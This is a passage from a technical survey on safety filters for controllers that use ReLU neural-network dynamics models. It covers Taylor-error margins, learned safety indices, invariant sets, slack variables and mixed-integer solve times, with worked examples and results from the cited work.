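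A controller can often replace the single M for all states with a smaller local one, because the interval arithmetic that supplies the pre-activation bounds also gives a range for each network output at the current state. Halving M cuts the second bound to a quarter. *TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) also recomputes the worst remainder at every step, but it estimates the derivative that the remainder depends on from its value one step earlier, so the result is not a proven bound. *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the remainder numerically from several intermediate states, which leaves only the error of that calculation to cover. However, its constraint is nonlinear in the action, so it would not fit into this program.

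### Restoring the guarantee

Hu and colleagues write that earlier work, citing MIND-SIS, usually neglects the remainder. This is true of the main program, but Wei and Liu's appendix has a lemma that deals with it. The controller adds a constant β to the index and replaces γ by a faster rate η:

∇φ(x)·f(x, u) ≤ max{−(φ(x) + β)/dt, −η}.

The lemma states that if β ≥ ε and η ≥ γ + ε/dt, every action that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the original decrease condition for φ. To prove it, multiply by dt and add φ(x), which shows that the linear prediction is at most max{−β, φ(x) − ηdt}. The true value exceeds the prediction by at most ε, so

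φ(x′) ≤ max{ε − β, φ(x) + ε − ηdt} ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt}.

With the smallest permitted values, β = ε and η = γ + ε/dt, the constraint simplifies to

∇φ(x)·f(x, u) ≤ max{−φ(x)/dt, −γ} − ε/dt.

The lemma therefore amounts to subtracting ε/dt from the right-hand side. Hu and colleagues' constraint has the same form, with their smaller ε.

The proof is valid for any correct ε, but it doesn't show that any action can satisfy the constraint. The left-hand side is at least −kM, since the gradient has length at most k and f has length at most M. With ε = 2kMdt, the subtracted term ε/dt is 2kM, twice the fastest rate at which the index can fall. In an unsafe state well away from the boundary, the index would have to fall at a rate of γ + 2kM, which is impossible.

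The problem extends into the safe set. With the cruder bound, the constraint has a solution only if −φ(x)/dt is at least kM, or equivalently φ(x) ≤ −kMdt. The index can rise by at most kMdt in one step, so every action from such a state is already safe and the constraint is unnecessary.

In the example, the constraint can't be satisfied at any distance d between 1 and 3. Even at d = 2, the slope is 0, so the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 5 − 8, which is false. At d = 2.7, the distance would have to shrink at a rate of about 7.8, but the limit is 4.

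Faster sampling does not help, because dt cancels in ε/dt. With the second-order bound it does not cancel, as these values for k = 1, M = 4 and H = 1 show:

| dt | 2kMdt | ½M²Hdt² | Extra rate, first bound | Extra rate, second bound | Fastest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 8 | 0.08 | 4 |

With the second bound and dt = 0.1, the constraint at d = 2.7 lets the distance grow by up to (0.255 − 0.08)/0.7 = 0.25, to 2.95. This is safe and only 0.05 less than the exact condition allows. At the boundary, d = 3, the distance must shrink at a rate of at least 0.8, well within the limit.

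In general, the second bound allows a positive γ only if dt < 2k/(MH), which is 0.5 here. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the system may be unable to move at full speed in the direction that lowers φ fastest. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove a sufficient condition for dynamics affine in the action. If every safe state has an action that satisfies the ordinary barrier rule by a fixed margin, then for a short enough time step, every safe state also has an action that covers the second-order term. Whether a learned model has actions with this margin depends on the parameters of the index, which the next section discusses.

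Real indices can be steeper and more curved than the example. In Wei and Liu's collision-avoidance experiment, the learned α₂ was 4.107, so k is at least 4.1, and the limits on speed, acceleration and turning rate give M ≈ 5.5. The cruder ε is then at least 45dt, so the learned β of 0.447 is large enough only if dt is below about 0.01. At top speed, the second derivative of φ with respect to heading alone reaches 8.2, so the second-order bound is at least 123dt². This is at least 1.2 at dt = 0.1, which exceeds β, and at least about 0.012 at dt = 0.01, so such an index needs fast sampling even with the better bound.

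The forward-pass check for rounding errors also detects linearization errors. If the true φ(x′) violates the decrease condition, the controller can solve the program again with φ linearized around the predicted next state instead of the current one. In the example, the first solution is d = 3.064 and the second is at most about 3.002, so a tiny margin covers the remaining error. This requires solving a second mixed-integer program within the same time step.

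### Between sampling instants

The decrease condition limits φ only at the sampling instants, but the machine keeps moving between them while the controller holds the action constant. Suppose a robot moves at speed 4 past a round obstacle and must stay at least 1 away from the obstacle's center. With dt = 0.1, the robot travels 0.4 per step. If two consecutive positions are exactly 1 from the center, the decrease condition holds, but halfway between them the distance is √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98.

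Every moment is within half a time step of a sample, and the state moves at a speed of at most M. So between two consecutive samples, φ can exceed the larger of the two sampled values by at most ½kMdt, which is 0.2 for the constants used above. If the path is straight and φ is twice differentiable, the excess is at most M²Hdt²/8, or 0.02, which matches the robot's shortfall.

Tan and colleagues require φ to be at most −kMdt at the end of each step, which guarantees safety throughout the step. This margin is very hard to meet from the boundary, because φ can fall by at most kMdt in one step. A margin of kMdt/2 is enough if φ satisfies it at both the start and end of the step.

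The linearized constraint with the second-order margin does better. If the path is straight and the current state is safe, then after a fraction s of the step

φ ≤ (1 − s)φ(x) − ½M²Hdt²·s(1 − s),

and neither term on the right is ever positive. So the margin that corrects the Taylor error also keeps the whole straight path safe, at no extra cost. It rules out the robot's shortcut past the obstacle, which the exact decrease condition allows.

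Real paths bend because speed and heading change during the step. Let A bound the rate at which the velocity ẋ changes. The second time derivative of φ along the real path is then at most C = M²H + kA, so the controller should subtract ½Cdt instead of ½M²Hdt. With A = 4, this margin is 1.0 instead of 0.8. Breeden and colleagues prove that a margin of this form keeps the system safe at all times. They assume known dynamics that are affine in the action, but the proof uses only the bound on the second derivative. If f gives the correct rate of change at the start of the step, the margin also covers the error from treating that rate as constant. *Robust Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Guaranteed Feasibility* (2026) also covers the time between samples, by using the worst remainder over the interval.

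Breeden and colleagues compared margins in simulations of a unicycle steering around an obstacle with a time step of 0.1. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants required a margin of about 10⁵⁰ in the rate of change, while their own improved first-order margins were 570 and 0.69, and the second-derivative margin was 0.13. The second-derivative margin kept a strip of only 0.013 along the boundary off limits, compared with more than 0.5 for the others. When they added a corridor 0.3 units wide, only the controllers with the second-derivative margin got the vehicle through.

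In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) doubt that guaranteeing safety between samples is worth the effort. They argue that the constants are difficult to estimate, that overestimates make the controller very cautious, and that at high sampling rates the violations may be too small to matter or even to detect. They accept a weaker guarantee that, with fast enough sampling, the state at the sampling instants stays as close to the safe set as the designer wishes. This is reasonable for a robot that comes within 0.98 of an obstacle instead of 1, and a designer who needs the full distance can increase d_min by 0.02.

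### Indices that need no Taylor step

If φ is piecewise linear, the program can encode the decrease condition exactly. The condition has the form φ(x′) ≤ r, where r is the known right-hand side. If φ is the maximum of several linear functions, as when the safe set is a convex polygon, this means that each of these functions is at most r at x′. These constraints are linear inequalities and need no new binary variables.

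Staying outside an obstacle is harder to encode, because the robot only has to be beyond one of its sides. One binary variable per side selects which side that is. For example, a designer can enclose a round obstacle of radius 1 in a regular octagon and require the next position to lie beyond at least one of the eight sides. This takes eight binary variables and also forbids a little space outside the obstacle, since the octagon's corners are 1.08 from the center.

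*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) gives such encodings for sets made of several polyhedra and for maxima of linear functions. *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes as obstacles in a mixed-integer program with a ReLU dynamics network.

The index can also be a ReLU network. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, train such networks as barrier functions for discrete-time systems. A controller can attach the index network to the output of the dynamics network and encode both with the same four inequalities per unstable neuron. This removes the Taylor error but adds binary variables, and the pre-activation bounds are usually looser in the added layers.

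An exact condition also lacks the linearized condition's protection between samples. A robot that moves 0.4 per step can cross a wall 0.3 thick even though both sampled positions are in permitted areas. To prevent this, the designer can enlarge every obstacle on all sides by half the longest possible step, which is 0.2 here.

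## Whether a safe action exists at every state

A linear decrease condition helps the solver find a safe action, but only where one exists. Suppose a car drives straight at an obstacle and must stay at least 0.5 away from it. Its speed is at most 2, it can brake or accelerate at up to 4, and the time step is 0.1. At distance 0.7 and speed 2, the plain index φ₀ = 0.5 − d is −0.2, so the state counts as safe. The car travels 0.2 during the next step whatever the controller does, because the action changes the speed first and the distance only later. Every action therefore brings the car to distance 0.5 and satisfies the decrease condition. But even full braking lowers the speed only to 1.6 during that step, so the distance will be 0.34 one step later, and no action available at distance 0.5 satisfies the condition.

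The car travels 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.6 while stopping from speed 2, so at that speed the controller must start braking at a distance of at least 1.1. In general, the controller must keep the system inside a control invariant set, which is a set where every state has an allowed action that keeps the system in the set. If the states with φ ≤ 0 form such a set, a system that starts there always has a safe action. The guarantee assumes this property, called persistent feasibility.

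### Adding speed to the index

For a car heading straight at the obstacle, a better index is φ = 0.5 − d + α₂v, where v is the speed and α₂ is a positive weight. In one step, φ changes by (v + α₂u)dt, where u is the acceleration, or by (v − 4α₂)dt under full braking. To keep φ from rising at top speed, α₂ must be at least 0.5. With α₂ = 0.25, a car on the boundary φ = 0 has no safe action at any speed above 1. With α₂ = 0.5, it always has a safe action, but at top speed it must stay 1.5 away from the obstacle, although 1.1 would be enough. A larger α₂ makes safe actions easier to find but excludes more of the space.

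SIS, the offline half of MIND-SIS, chooses such weights automatically. The index contains a reshaped version of φ₀, weighted time derivatives of φ₀ and a constant β. For collision avoidance, this gives the formula with α₁, α₂ and β from the previous section.

In continuous time, a system can leave the safe set only by passing through φ = 0, so *Zero-shot Transferable and Persistently Feasible Safe Control for High Dimensional Systems* (2023) requires a φ-lowering action only at states where φ = 0. In discrete time, the system can jump across the boundary. Since φ changes by at most kMdt per step, Wei and Liu consider the band B of states with |φ(x)| ≤ kMdt. The infeasible part, B*, contains the states in B where every allowed action violates the decrease condition. If B* is empty, every state with φ ≤ 0 has a safe action, because a state below the band cannot cross the boundary in one step.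 To guarantee a return from any unsafe state as well, B has to be the whole state space.

The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that needs no derivatives, to try to make B* empty. In each generation, CMA-ES draws many candidate values of α₁, α₂ and β from a multivariate normal distribution. For each candidate, the program samples states from B and computes the share that has no safe action. The best candidates determine the mean and covariance of the next generation's distribution. Nobody has proved that this process brings the share to zero, although CMA-ES tends to converge quickly in practice.

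For collision avoidance, Wei and Liu sampled 40,000 states around one obstacle. The search returned α₁ = 0.172, α₂ = 4.107 and β = 0.447, and with these values every sampled state had a safe action.

The search does not reward leaving the vehicle room to move, and these values leave it very little. With a minimum distance of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues used for the same task, the published formula makes the learned index positive for a stationary vehicle anywhere within 5.4 of the obstacle, in a space that extends only 10 in each direction. The hand-tuned index that Wei and Liu used for comparison (α₁ = 2, α₂ = 1, β = 0.1) lets the vehicle stand as close as 0.59. Wei and Liu describe the learned index as more conservative.

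The condition φ ≤ 0 also admits some states too close to the obstacle if the vehicle is moving away fast enough. Wei and Liu therefore prove invariance for the states that satisfy both φ ≤ 0 and φ₀ ≤ 0, with a small correction for the Taylor error. Their proof requires α₂ to be less than β/(2M), which is about 0.04, but the learned value is 100 times that, so the proof does not apply. For a single round obstacle, a shorter argument still shows invariance. Within a distance of 5.4, φ ≤ 0 holds only if the vehicle is moving away, and a straight step that starts by moving away from a point never brings the vehicle closer to it. From farther out, one step of at most 0.2 cannot reach the forbidden zone.

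### Results on random tasks

Wei and Liu tested three indices on 100 random collision-avoidance tasks and 100 tasks of following a target while staying between a minimum and maximum distance from it. They counted a task as a success if the vehicle never violated the original safety requirement and never reached a state without a safe action.

| Task | Index | Success | Safety violation | No safe action at some point |
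|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | plain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | hand-tuned | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Collision avoidance | learned | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Following | plain | 43% | 56% | 57% |
| Following | hand-tuned | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Following | learned | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The plain index failed every collision-avoidance task, partly because of the chosen starting states. With the hand-tuned index, 11% of these tasks reached a state with no safe action, yet none ended in a collision. The index's formula suggests why. For a vehicle driving straight at the obstacle with a minimum distance of 0.5, this index is 0.35 − d² + v. At top speed its boundary lies at d = 1.53, where the index rises at a rate of 2dv − 4 ≈ 2.1 even under full braking. The decrease condition therefore has no solution, although the vehicle can stop within 0.6 and would still be more than 0.9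 from the obstacle.

These results are weaker evidence for the learned index than the row of 100% suggests. The success measure ignores whether the vehicle reached its destination, which matters for an index this cautious. Even with no failures in 100 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The simulation also modeled the vehicle with the dynamics network itself, so the network's predictions were always right.

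Wei and Liu also applied the learned collision index, unchanged, to scenes with several obstacles. They expect a safe action to remain available as long as at most one obstacle is critical at a time. Between two nearby obstacles, there may be actions that satisfy each obstacle's safety condition but none that satisfies both.

### From sampled states to all states

A vehicle will almost never be in exactly one of the sampled states. Wei and Liu close this gap with a lemma. Suppose every state x in B has a sampled state y within a distance δ. Let k_f be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics network with respect to the state, so that for the same action its outputs at x and y differ by at most k_f·δ. The lemma requires each sampled state to have an action that satisfies the decrease condition with a margin:

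φ(y + f(y, u)dt) ≤ max{0, φ(y) − γdt} − ε, where ε = k(1 + k_f·dt)δ.

The proof applies the same action u at x. The two current states are at most δ apart, and the network's predictions add at most k_f·δ·dt, so the next states are at most (1 + k_f·dt)δ apart. The values of φ there differ by at most k times that distance, which is exactly ε. Therefore

φ(x + f(x, u)dt) ≤ max{0, φ(y) − γdt}.

The published proof ends here, but the right-hand side contains φ(y), and the decrease condition at x needs φ(x). Suppose k = 1, δ = 0.1, γdt = 0.1, φ(y) = 0.5 and φ(x) = 0.4. The proof shows that the next index is at most 0.4, while the condition at x requires 0.3. Because φ(y) exceeds φ(x) by at most kδ, adding kδ to the margin repairs the proof:

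ε = k(2 + k_f·dt)δ.

Hu and colleagues include this extra term in the corresponding result for BOND, which also has a term for the error of their relaxation.

The lemma needs far more samples than the experiment used. At a sampled state with φ(y) = 0, the index must fall by ε in one step, but it can fall by at most kMdt. The constant k cancels, which leaves

δ ≤ Mdt/(2 + k_f·dt).

At top speed, k_f is at least 2 if the network reproduces how the heading affects the direction of travel. With M ≈ 5.5 and dt = 0.1, δ can then be at most 0.25. A regular grid this dense needs about 2.6 million states to cover the whole state range of 20 × 20 × 4 × 2π, while 40,000 states spread over the same range give δ ≈ 0.7. With dt = 0.01, which is needed to keep the learned index's Taylor error small, the grid would require about 18 billion states. Sampling only the band near the boundary would reduce these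 numbers. But Wei and Liu tested only whether each sampled state had a safe action, without the margin ε, so the lemma does not extend their experimental finding, that no sampled state lacked one, to all states.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Wei and Liu acknowledge. If each of n variables has a range of length L, a grid of cubes with half-diagonal δ needs (L√n/(2δ))ⁿ samples. For L = 4 and δ = 0.25, this is about 66,000 samples with four variables, 69 billion with eight and 2 × 10¹⁷ with twelve.

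The offline test also differs from the online program, because the lemma uses the exact index while the controller uses the linearized condition. For example, when a vehicle stands still with the obstacle directly to its side, accelerating moves it at right angles to the obstacle and turning on the spot does not move it, so the linearized rate of change of φ is 0 for every action. If φ is 0 there, the exact condition allows the vehicle to stay still, but the linearized condition with any Taylor margin requires φ to decrease, so it has no solution for any choice of α₁, α₂ and β.

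If φ is positive, the linearized condition fails even without a margin. The exact condition can still have a solution, because accelerating and turning at the same time lowers the learned index by up to 0.5 in a step of 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the affected states have speeds below 0.008 and headings within 0.35 degrees of sideways, so a random sample of 40,000 states would most likely contain none of them. A designer should run the offline test with the same condition that the controller will use and add a fallback action, such as standing still, that can pass the forward-pass check.

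### Control invariant sets made of boxes

Testing whole regions at once avoids the gaps between samples. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, construct a control invariant set directly, without a safety index. They divide the safe set into boxes and repeatedly remove those from which they cannot show that the system is able to stay inside:

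1. For each box, look for a single action that takes every state in the box into the current set.
2. If the search fails, split the box in two and try again, down to a smallest box size.
3. Remove the smallest boxes that still fail, and repeat with the remaining set until nothing changes.

In an example with one state variable, the next state is 1.5x + u, where u is between −0.5 and 0.5, the safe states run from −2 to 2, and the boxes have width 0.5. In the first round, the box from 1.5 to 2 fails because even u = −0.5 sends its states to between 1.75 and 2.5. The box from 1 to 1.5 passes because the same action sends its states to between 1 and 1.75. In the second round, the remaining set ends at 1.5, so this box fails too. The negative side behaves the same way. In the third round, every box between −1 and 1 passes, and the algorithm stops. The result is the largest possible invariant set,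 because from any state above 1 or below −1, the system moves farther from zero whatever the action. With boxes of width 2, the algorithm would have removed every box.

When the model is a network, finding a common action is itself a mixed-integer program. The program takes the edges of the box as the input range and carries lower and upper bounds through every layer, with the action as an unknown. Three binary variables per ReLU unit record whether the unit is off for the whole box, on for the whole box, or mixed. Before solving the program, Li and colleagues use plain interval arithmetic to discard boxes that cannot reach the current set under any action.

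The algorithm must stop, because each round except the last removes at least one of finitely many smallest boxes. If the final set is not empty, each of its boxes has an action that takes every state in the box back into the set. This proves the set is invariant without sampling or Lipschitz constants. The method can reject usable states, because it requires one action for a whole box and its bounds are loose, but it can wrongly accept one only through numerical errors in the solver.

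The controller then adds the set to its online program as a constraint. Binary variables make the predicted state lie on one side of each excluded box, as they did for the octagon around an obstacle. This lets the controller plan several steps ahead, whereas MIND-SIS plans only one. Li and colleagues prove that if the system starts in the set, requiring only the first predicted state to lie in the set guarantees that the program has a solution at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility in model predictive control.

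One test of the method used a car 5 meters long and 2 meters wide, driving at 6 meters per second in a lane 3.5 meters wide. The network had two hidden layers, with 8 and 4 units, and predicted two state variables: the car's lateral position and a combination of that position and its heading. With steering limited to 5 degrees and a grid of 32 × 32 boxes, the algorithm finished in 27 rounds, compared with a theoretical maximum of 1,025. It solved 5,478 mixed-integer programs in about seven minutes, averaging 0.077 seconds each. Halving the box width gave a larger safe set but took 48 rounds. With steering of up to 20 degrees, the car could remain safe from every state in the original safe box, so one round was enough.

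Online, the controller planned five steps ahead in 0.0074 seconds on average, much less than the 0.1-second time step. In the simulations, the car stayed in the set even when the controller had to track the left and right lane boundaries in turn.

Such a small example is weak evidence about larger systems, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 32 divisions per variable has 1,024 boxes for two variables, about a million for four and a billion for six. At the same time per box, four variables would take about five days on the same computer, and a larger network would make each program slower to solve. Li and colleagues point out that many boxes can be processed in parallel, which reduces the running time but not the exponential growth. The set also applies to only one fixed safe region, whereas an index based on distance moves with the obstacle.

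Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, keep the boxes but drop the mixed-integer programs, which they consider an obstacle to handling larger networks. For each box, they bound the predicted next state from below and above by functions that are affine in the action. The action space then splits into finitely many regions, and the test for the box gives the same result throughout each region, so trying one action per region is enough. Their method also accepts smooth networks and models that add a network's correction to known equations. It computes both a set that is certainly invariant and an outer set that contains every invariant set. The difference between the two is the most that a finer grid could add to the first set.

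### Algebraic proofs

When the dynamics have a suitable formula, algebra can cover all states without a grid. In *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2022) use polynomial equations and inequalities to describe the possible counterexamples. These are boundary states where even the best action fails to lower φ. They look for an algebraic identity that proves no such state exists. For instance, no number x satisfies both x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, because the left-hand sides add up to −1 and two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum. A theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees that such an identity exists whenever a system of polynomial conditions has no solution. The same search can also adjust the parameters of φ.

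*Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (Chen, Zhao and Liu, 2023) extends the approach to recovery from unsafe states and to action limits that depend on the state. Finding an index for a simulated vehicle took about 25 seconds, and the vehicle had no safety violations when using it. But the vehicle could brake from top speed to a standstill in one time step, which makes the problem much easier than Wei and Liu's.

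Both methods require dynamics that are affine in the action and that become polynomial after a substitution, such as replacing sin θ and cos θ with new variables. A ReLU network generally meets neither condition. A designer could in principle treat each of the network's linear regions separately, but there may be far too many. Chen and colleagues describe evolutionary search as hard to scale, but the computation their own method needs also grows exponentially, with the number of action components and constraints.

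### Slack variables

If the program has no solution, the controller still has to send the machine some action. A common remedy is a slack variable σ ≥ 0 that loosens the decrease condition to

φ(x′) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt} + σ,

together with a penalty on σ in the objective. The program then always has a solution, but the original condition holds only when σ = 0. *V-OCBF* (2025) adds such a variable to a learned barrier filter because action limits can make its program infeasible, and reports that the slack stayed close to zero in its experiments.

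The slack can be positive even when a safe action exists. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a quadratic penalty generally leaves a small violation at any finite weight. In the example solved by hand earlier, the policy proposed u = 0.2 and the nearest safe action was 0.5. With a penalty of 100σ², the filter returns about 0.497, with a slack of 0.003. A linear penalty cσ avoids this violation for any c above 0.6, because any slack then adds more to the objective than it removes by keeping the action closer to 0.2. Wei and Liu instead solve the program without slack first and add slack only if that fails, so a positive slack indicates that the strict program had no solution.

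If the slack has a known upper bound, part of the guarantee still holds. *Power System CBFs* (2026) derives such a result for its continuous-time filter, in which bounded slack enlarges the set the system stays in. For the decrease condition, suppose σ is at most σ_max and the system starts in a safe state. If σ_max ≤ γdt, the index never exceeds σ_max. If σ_max is larger, the index can rise by σ_max − γdt at every step, without limit.

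How much the slack helps also depends on the index. In the speeding car example, the next distance is 0.34 whether the car brakes or accelerates, so with the plain index every action needs the same slack of 0.16, and the penalty gives the controller no reason to brake. If the index includes speed, braking hardest needs the least slack. This fits the experiments, where almost every task in which the plain index ran out of safe actions also ended in a violation, while none did with the hand-tuned index.

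Planning several steps ahead does not ensure that a safe action exists at every state. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) points out that simply loosening the constraints of a multi-step filter keeps its program solvable but does not guarantee that the system will return to safety. It proposes a modified program that guarantees this.

### When the network keeps learning

A reinforcement-learning agent usually retrains its dynamics network as it collects data. Each update changes f and with it the set of safe actions at every state, so the guarantee from a learned index or an invariant set does not carry over to the new network. The designer has to repeat the synthesis, which can be too slow for an agent that updates its network every few minutes. Hu and colleagues report that synthesis took 4.57 hours on a laptop for the ordinary index and 19.4 hours for the stricter index that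 their relaxation needs.

The designer can test the old parameters on the new network, which takes one round of tests instead of a full search, and search again only if some states fail. The box method can also save work by starting from the old invariant set instead of the whole safe set. A nonempty result is still valid, but it can't be larger than the old set.

A small enough update may not need a new test. If the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most Δ for every state and action, then their predictions of the next value of φ for the same action differ by at most kΔdt. Every state whose old action had at least that much margin therefore still has a safe action. The designer has to prove the bound Δ over the whole input range, because a small average change on the training data does not rule out a large change elsewhere. Until one of these checks succeeds, the agent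 can collect data with the old network and its index while the new network trains in the background.

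## Branch and bound, solve times and network-size limits

The controller must find a safe action before the control step ends. It uses branch and bound, an exact method, to search the settings of the binary variables. The search is often fast for small networks, but adding one layer can increase the solve time from a fraction of a second to minutes.

### How the search works

As in the method for tightening pre-activation bounds, the solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1. The best objective value of this relaxation is a lower bound: no setting with whole-number binaries can have a lower one. Branch and bound uses these bounds to avoid checking every setting:

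1. Solve the relaxation. If every δ happens to be 0 or 1, the solution is optimal for the original program too.
2. Otherwise, branch: pick a δ with a fractional value and create two subproblems, one with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1.
3. Solve the relaxation of each subproblem. A solution in which every δ is 0 or 1 satisfies all the original constraints, and the best one found so far is the incumbent.
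4. Prune: discard each subproblem whose relaxation has no solution, or whose lower bound is no better than the incumbent's objective value.
5. Branch on the remaining subproblems until none are left. The incumbent is then optimal.

The two-neuron program from the encoding section is an example. Its safe actions satisfy |u| ≥ 0.5. If the policy proposes u = 0.4, the objective is (u − 0.4)².

| Fixed binaries | Best u in the relaxation | Objective | Consequence |
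|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0 | fractional binaries: branch on δ₁ |
| δ₁ = 1 | 0.4 | 0 | δ₂ fractional: branch on δ₂ |
| δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | first incumbent |
| δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 1 | – | – | no solution: prune |
| δ₁ = 0 | 0 | 0.16 | worse than 0.01: prune |

The last row rules out every negative action at once, without checking the two settings of δ₂ separately. This doesn't work with the original proposal of u = 0.2, because the relaxation with δ₁ = 0 has a bound of 0.04, below the incumbent's objective of 0.09. The solver has to split that half as well, and it ends up solving seven small programs to cover four settings. Branch and bound saves work when the bounds are tight enough to discard large groups of settings.

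At any moment, the optimum lies between the lowest bound among the open subproblems and the incumbent's value. Solvers usually stop once the gap between these two values is small enough. They speed up the search with preprocessing, extra inequalities that cut off fractional solutions, and heuristics for finding good incumbents early.

### The worst case

With N unstable neurons there are up to 2^N on/off settings, and in the worst case the search must check nearly all of them. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network.

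Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little randomness to the weights does not, in general, make hard instances easy. He translates logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer and four ReLU units per clause, so that finding the network's largest output solves the puzzle. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never changes the answer. An exact method that was fast on average for all such noisy networks would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

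Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. His networks also have one input for each variable in the puzzle, so harder puzzles need more inputs. By contrast, a vehicle controller has two action components, whatever the size of its dynamics network.

### Why choosing a single action is easier

The controller has measured the state, so only the action can vary. With two action components, the possible inputs form a rectangle. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line across this rectangle, and the lines divide it into linear regions.

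The first line creates two regions. Each further line can cross all the earlier ones, so the kth line adds at most k regions. One hundred lines therefore create at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051

regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives this count as the exact maximum for a single layer. Within each of these regions the first layer is affine, so the units of a second layer again switch along straight lines and can divide each region further. Two layers of 50 units allow at most 1,276 × 1,276 regions, or about 1.63 million.

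| Hidden layers | On-off patterns | Regions at most |
|---|---|---|
| one of 100 | 10³⁰ | 5,051 |
| two of 50 | 10³⁰ | 1.63 million |
| two of 100 | 10⁶⁰ | 25.5 million |
| three of 50 | 10⁴⁵ | 2.1 billion |
| three of 100 | 10⁹⁰ | 130 billion |

If the four state variables could vary too, a single layer of 100 units would allow up to 1.27 billion regions instead of 5,051.

For a network of fixed depth with a fixed number of free inputs, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the width. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists all the regions layer by layer and solves one linear program in each. With n units per layer, H hidden layers and d free inputs, it takes time roughly proportional to n^(Hd). They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the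 worst case, under a common assumption about how hard logic puzzles are. If the depth can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard again, even with a single input.

Branch and bound benefits less reliably from the small number of regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's pre-activation depends directly on the action. Once the solver has fixed some of the binaries, the relaxation is infeasible if no action produces that combination, so the solver can discard it immediately. In a deeper network, the second layer receives relaxed outputs from the first, and the solver may not rule out an impossible combination until it has fixed many more binaries.

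Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports this at the start of training and throughout it. Plate and colleagues counted about 6,700 regions on average in trained networks with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units, compared with the maximum of 3.7 trillion given by the formula above.

However, a network with few regions can still take a long time to minimize. The commercial solver Gurobi took 147 seconds on average to find the minimum of these networks. At a millisecond per region, solving a small program in each of the 6,700 regions would take about 7 seconds, plus the time to find the regions. When Plate and colleagues penalized large weights during training, the networks had more regions, about 8,600, but Gurobi needed only 10 seconds. Solve time depends on the quality of the relaxation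 as well as the number of regions, and the next section covers ways to improve both.

### Planning several steps ahead

A controller that plans over several steps loses most of this advantage. Its program must contain one copy of the dynamics network per step, and the state fed into the network, which is a constant in the one-step program, becomes an unknown from the second step on. The depth of the combined network and the number of free inputs both grow with the horizon.

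For a vehicle with two action components, four state variables and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the first copy of the network has two free inputs and at most 5,051 regions. The second copy's input depends on two actions with two components each, so it varies in four dimensions, and each earlier region can split into about 4.1 million. The third copy's input varies in all six dimensions.

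| Steps planned | Binary variables at most | Regions at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,051 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 300 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The pre-activation bounds also get looser with every step. Later copies of the network receive a widening range of possible states instead of exact numbers, so more of their neurons are unstable.

Short horizons are still possible with very small networks, such as the one with 12 hidden units in Li and colleagues' lane-keeping controller.

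A compromise is to keep only the first step exact. In *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations*, Nurkanović (2026) does this for systems with discrete controls, such as equipment that is either on or off. His controller keeps the first discrete decision a whole number and either fixes the later ones in advance or lets them take fractional values. In a simulated data-center cooling task, the complete method cut the average computation time after each measurement by 94% compared with an established solver and changed the total cost by less than 1%.

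The same idea should work for a ReLU dynamics network, because the decrease condition applies only to the first predicted state. Relaxing later copies of the network affects how well the controller plans, but not whether its next action is safe under the network's predictions.

### The first measurements of MIND

Wei and Liu timed MIND on a desktop computer with a 24-core AMD Threadripper 3960X processor and 128 GB of memory, using the commercial solver CPLEX. The vehicle had to follow randomly generated references, 500 for each of three networks, without a safety constraint. They compared MIND with random shooting, which tries many random actions and keeps the best, and with Ipopt, a widely used solver for smooth nonlinear problems. Each cell gives the average tracking error and the average time per decision. (Their layer counts include the output layer, so what they call a 3-layer network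 has two hidden layers.)

| Method | Two hidden layers of 50 | Two of 100 | Three of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | below 10⁻⁸, 0.364 s | below 10⁻⁸, 0.838 s | below 10⁻⁸, 1.235 s |
| Shooting, 1,000 samples | 0.129, 0.021 s | 0.128, 0.100 s | 0.128, 0.029 s |
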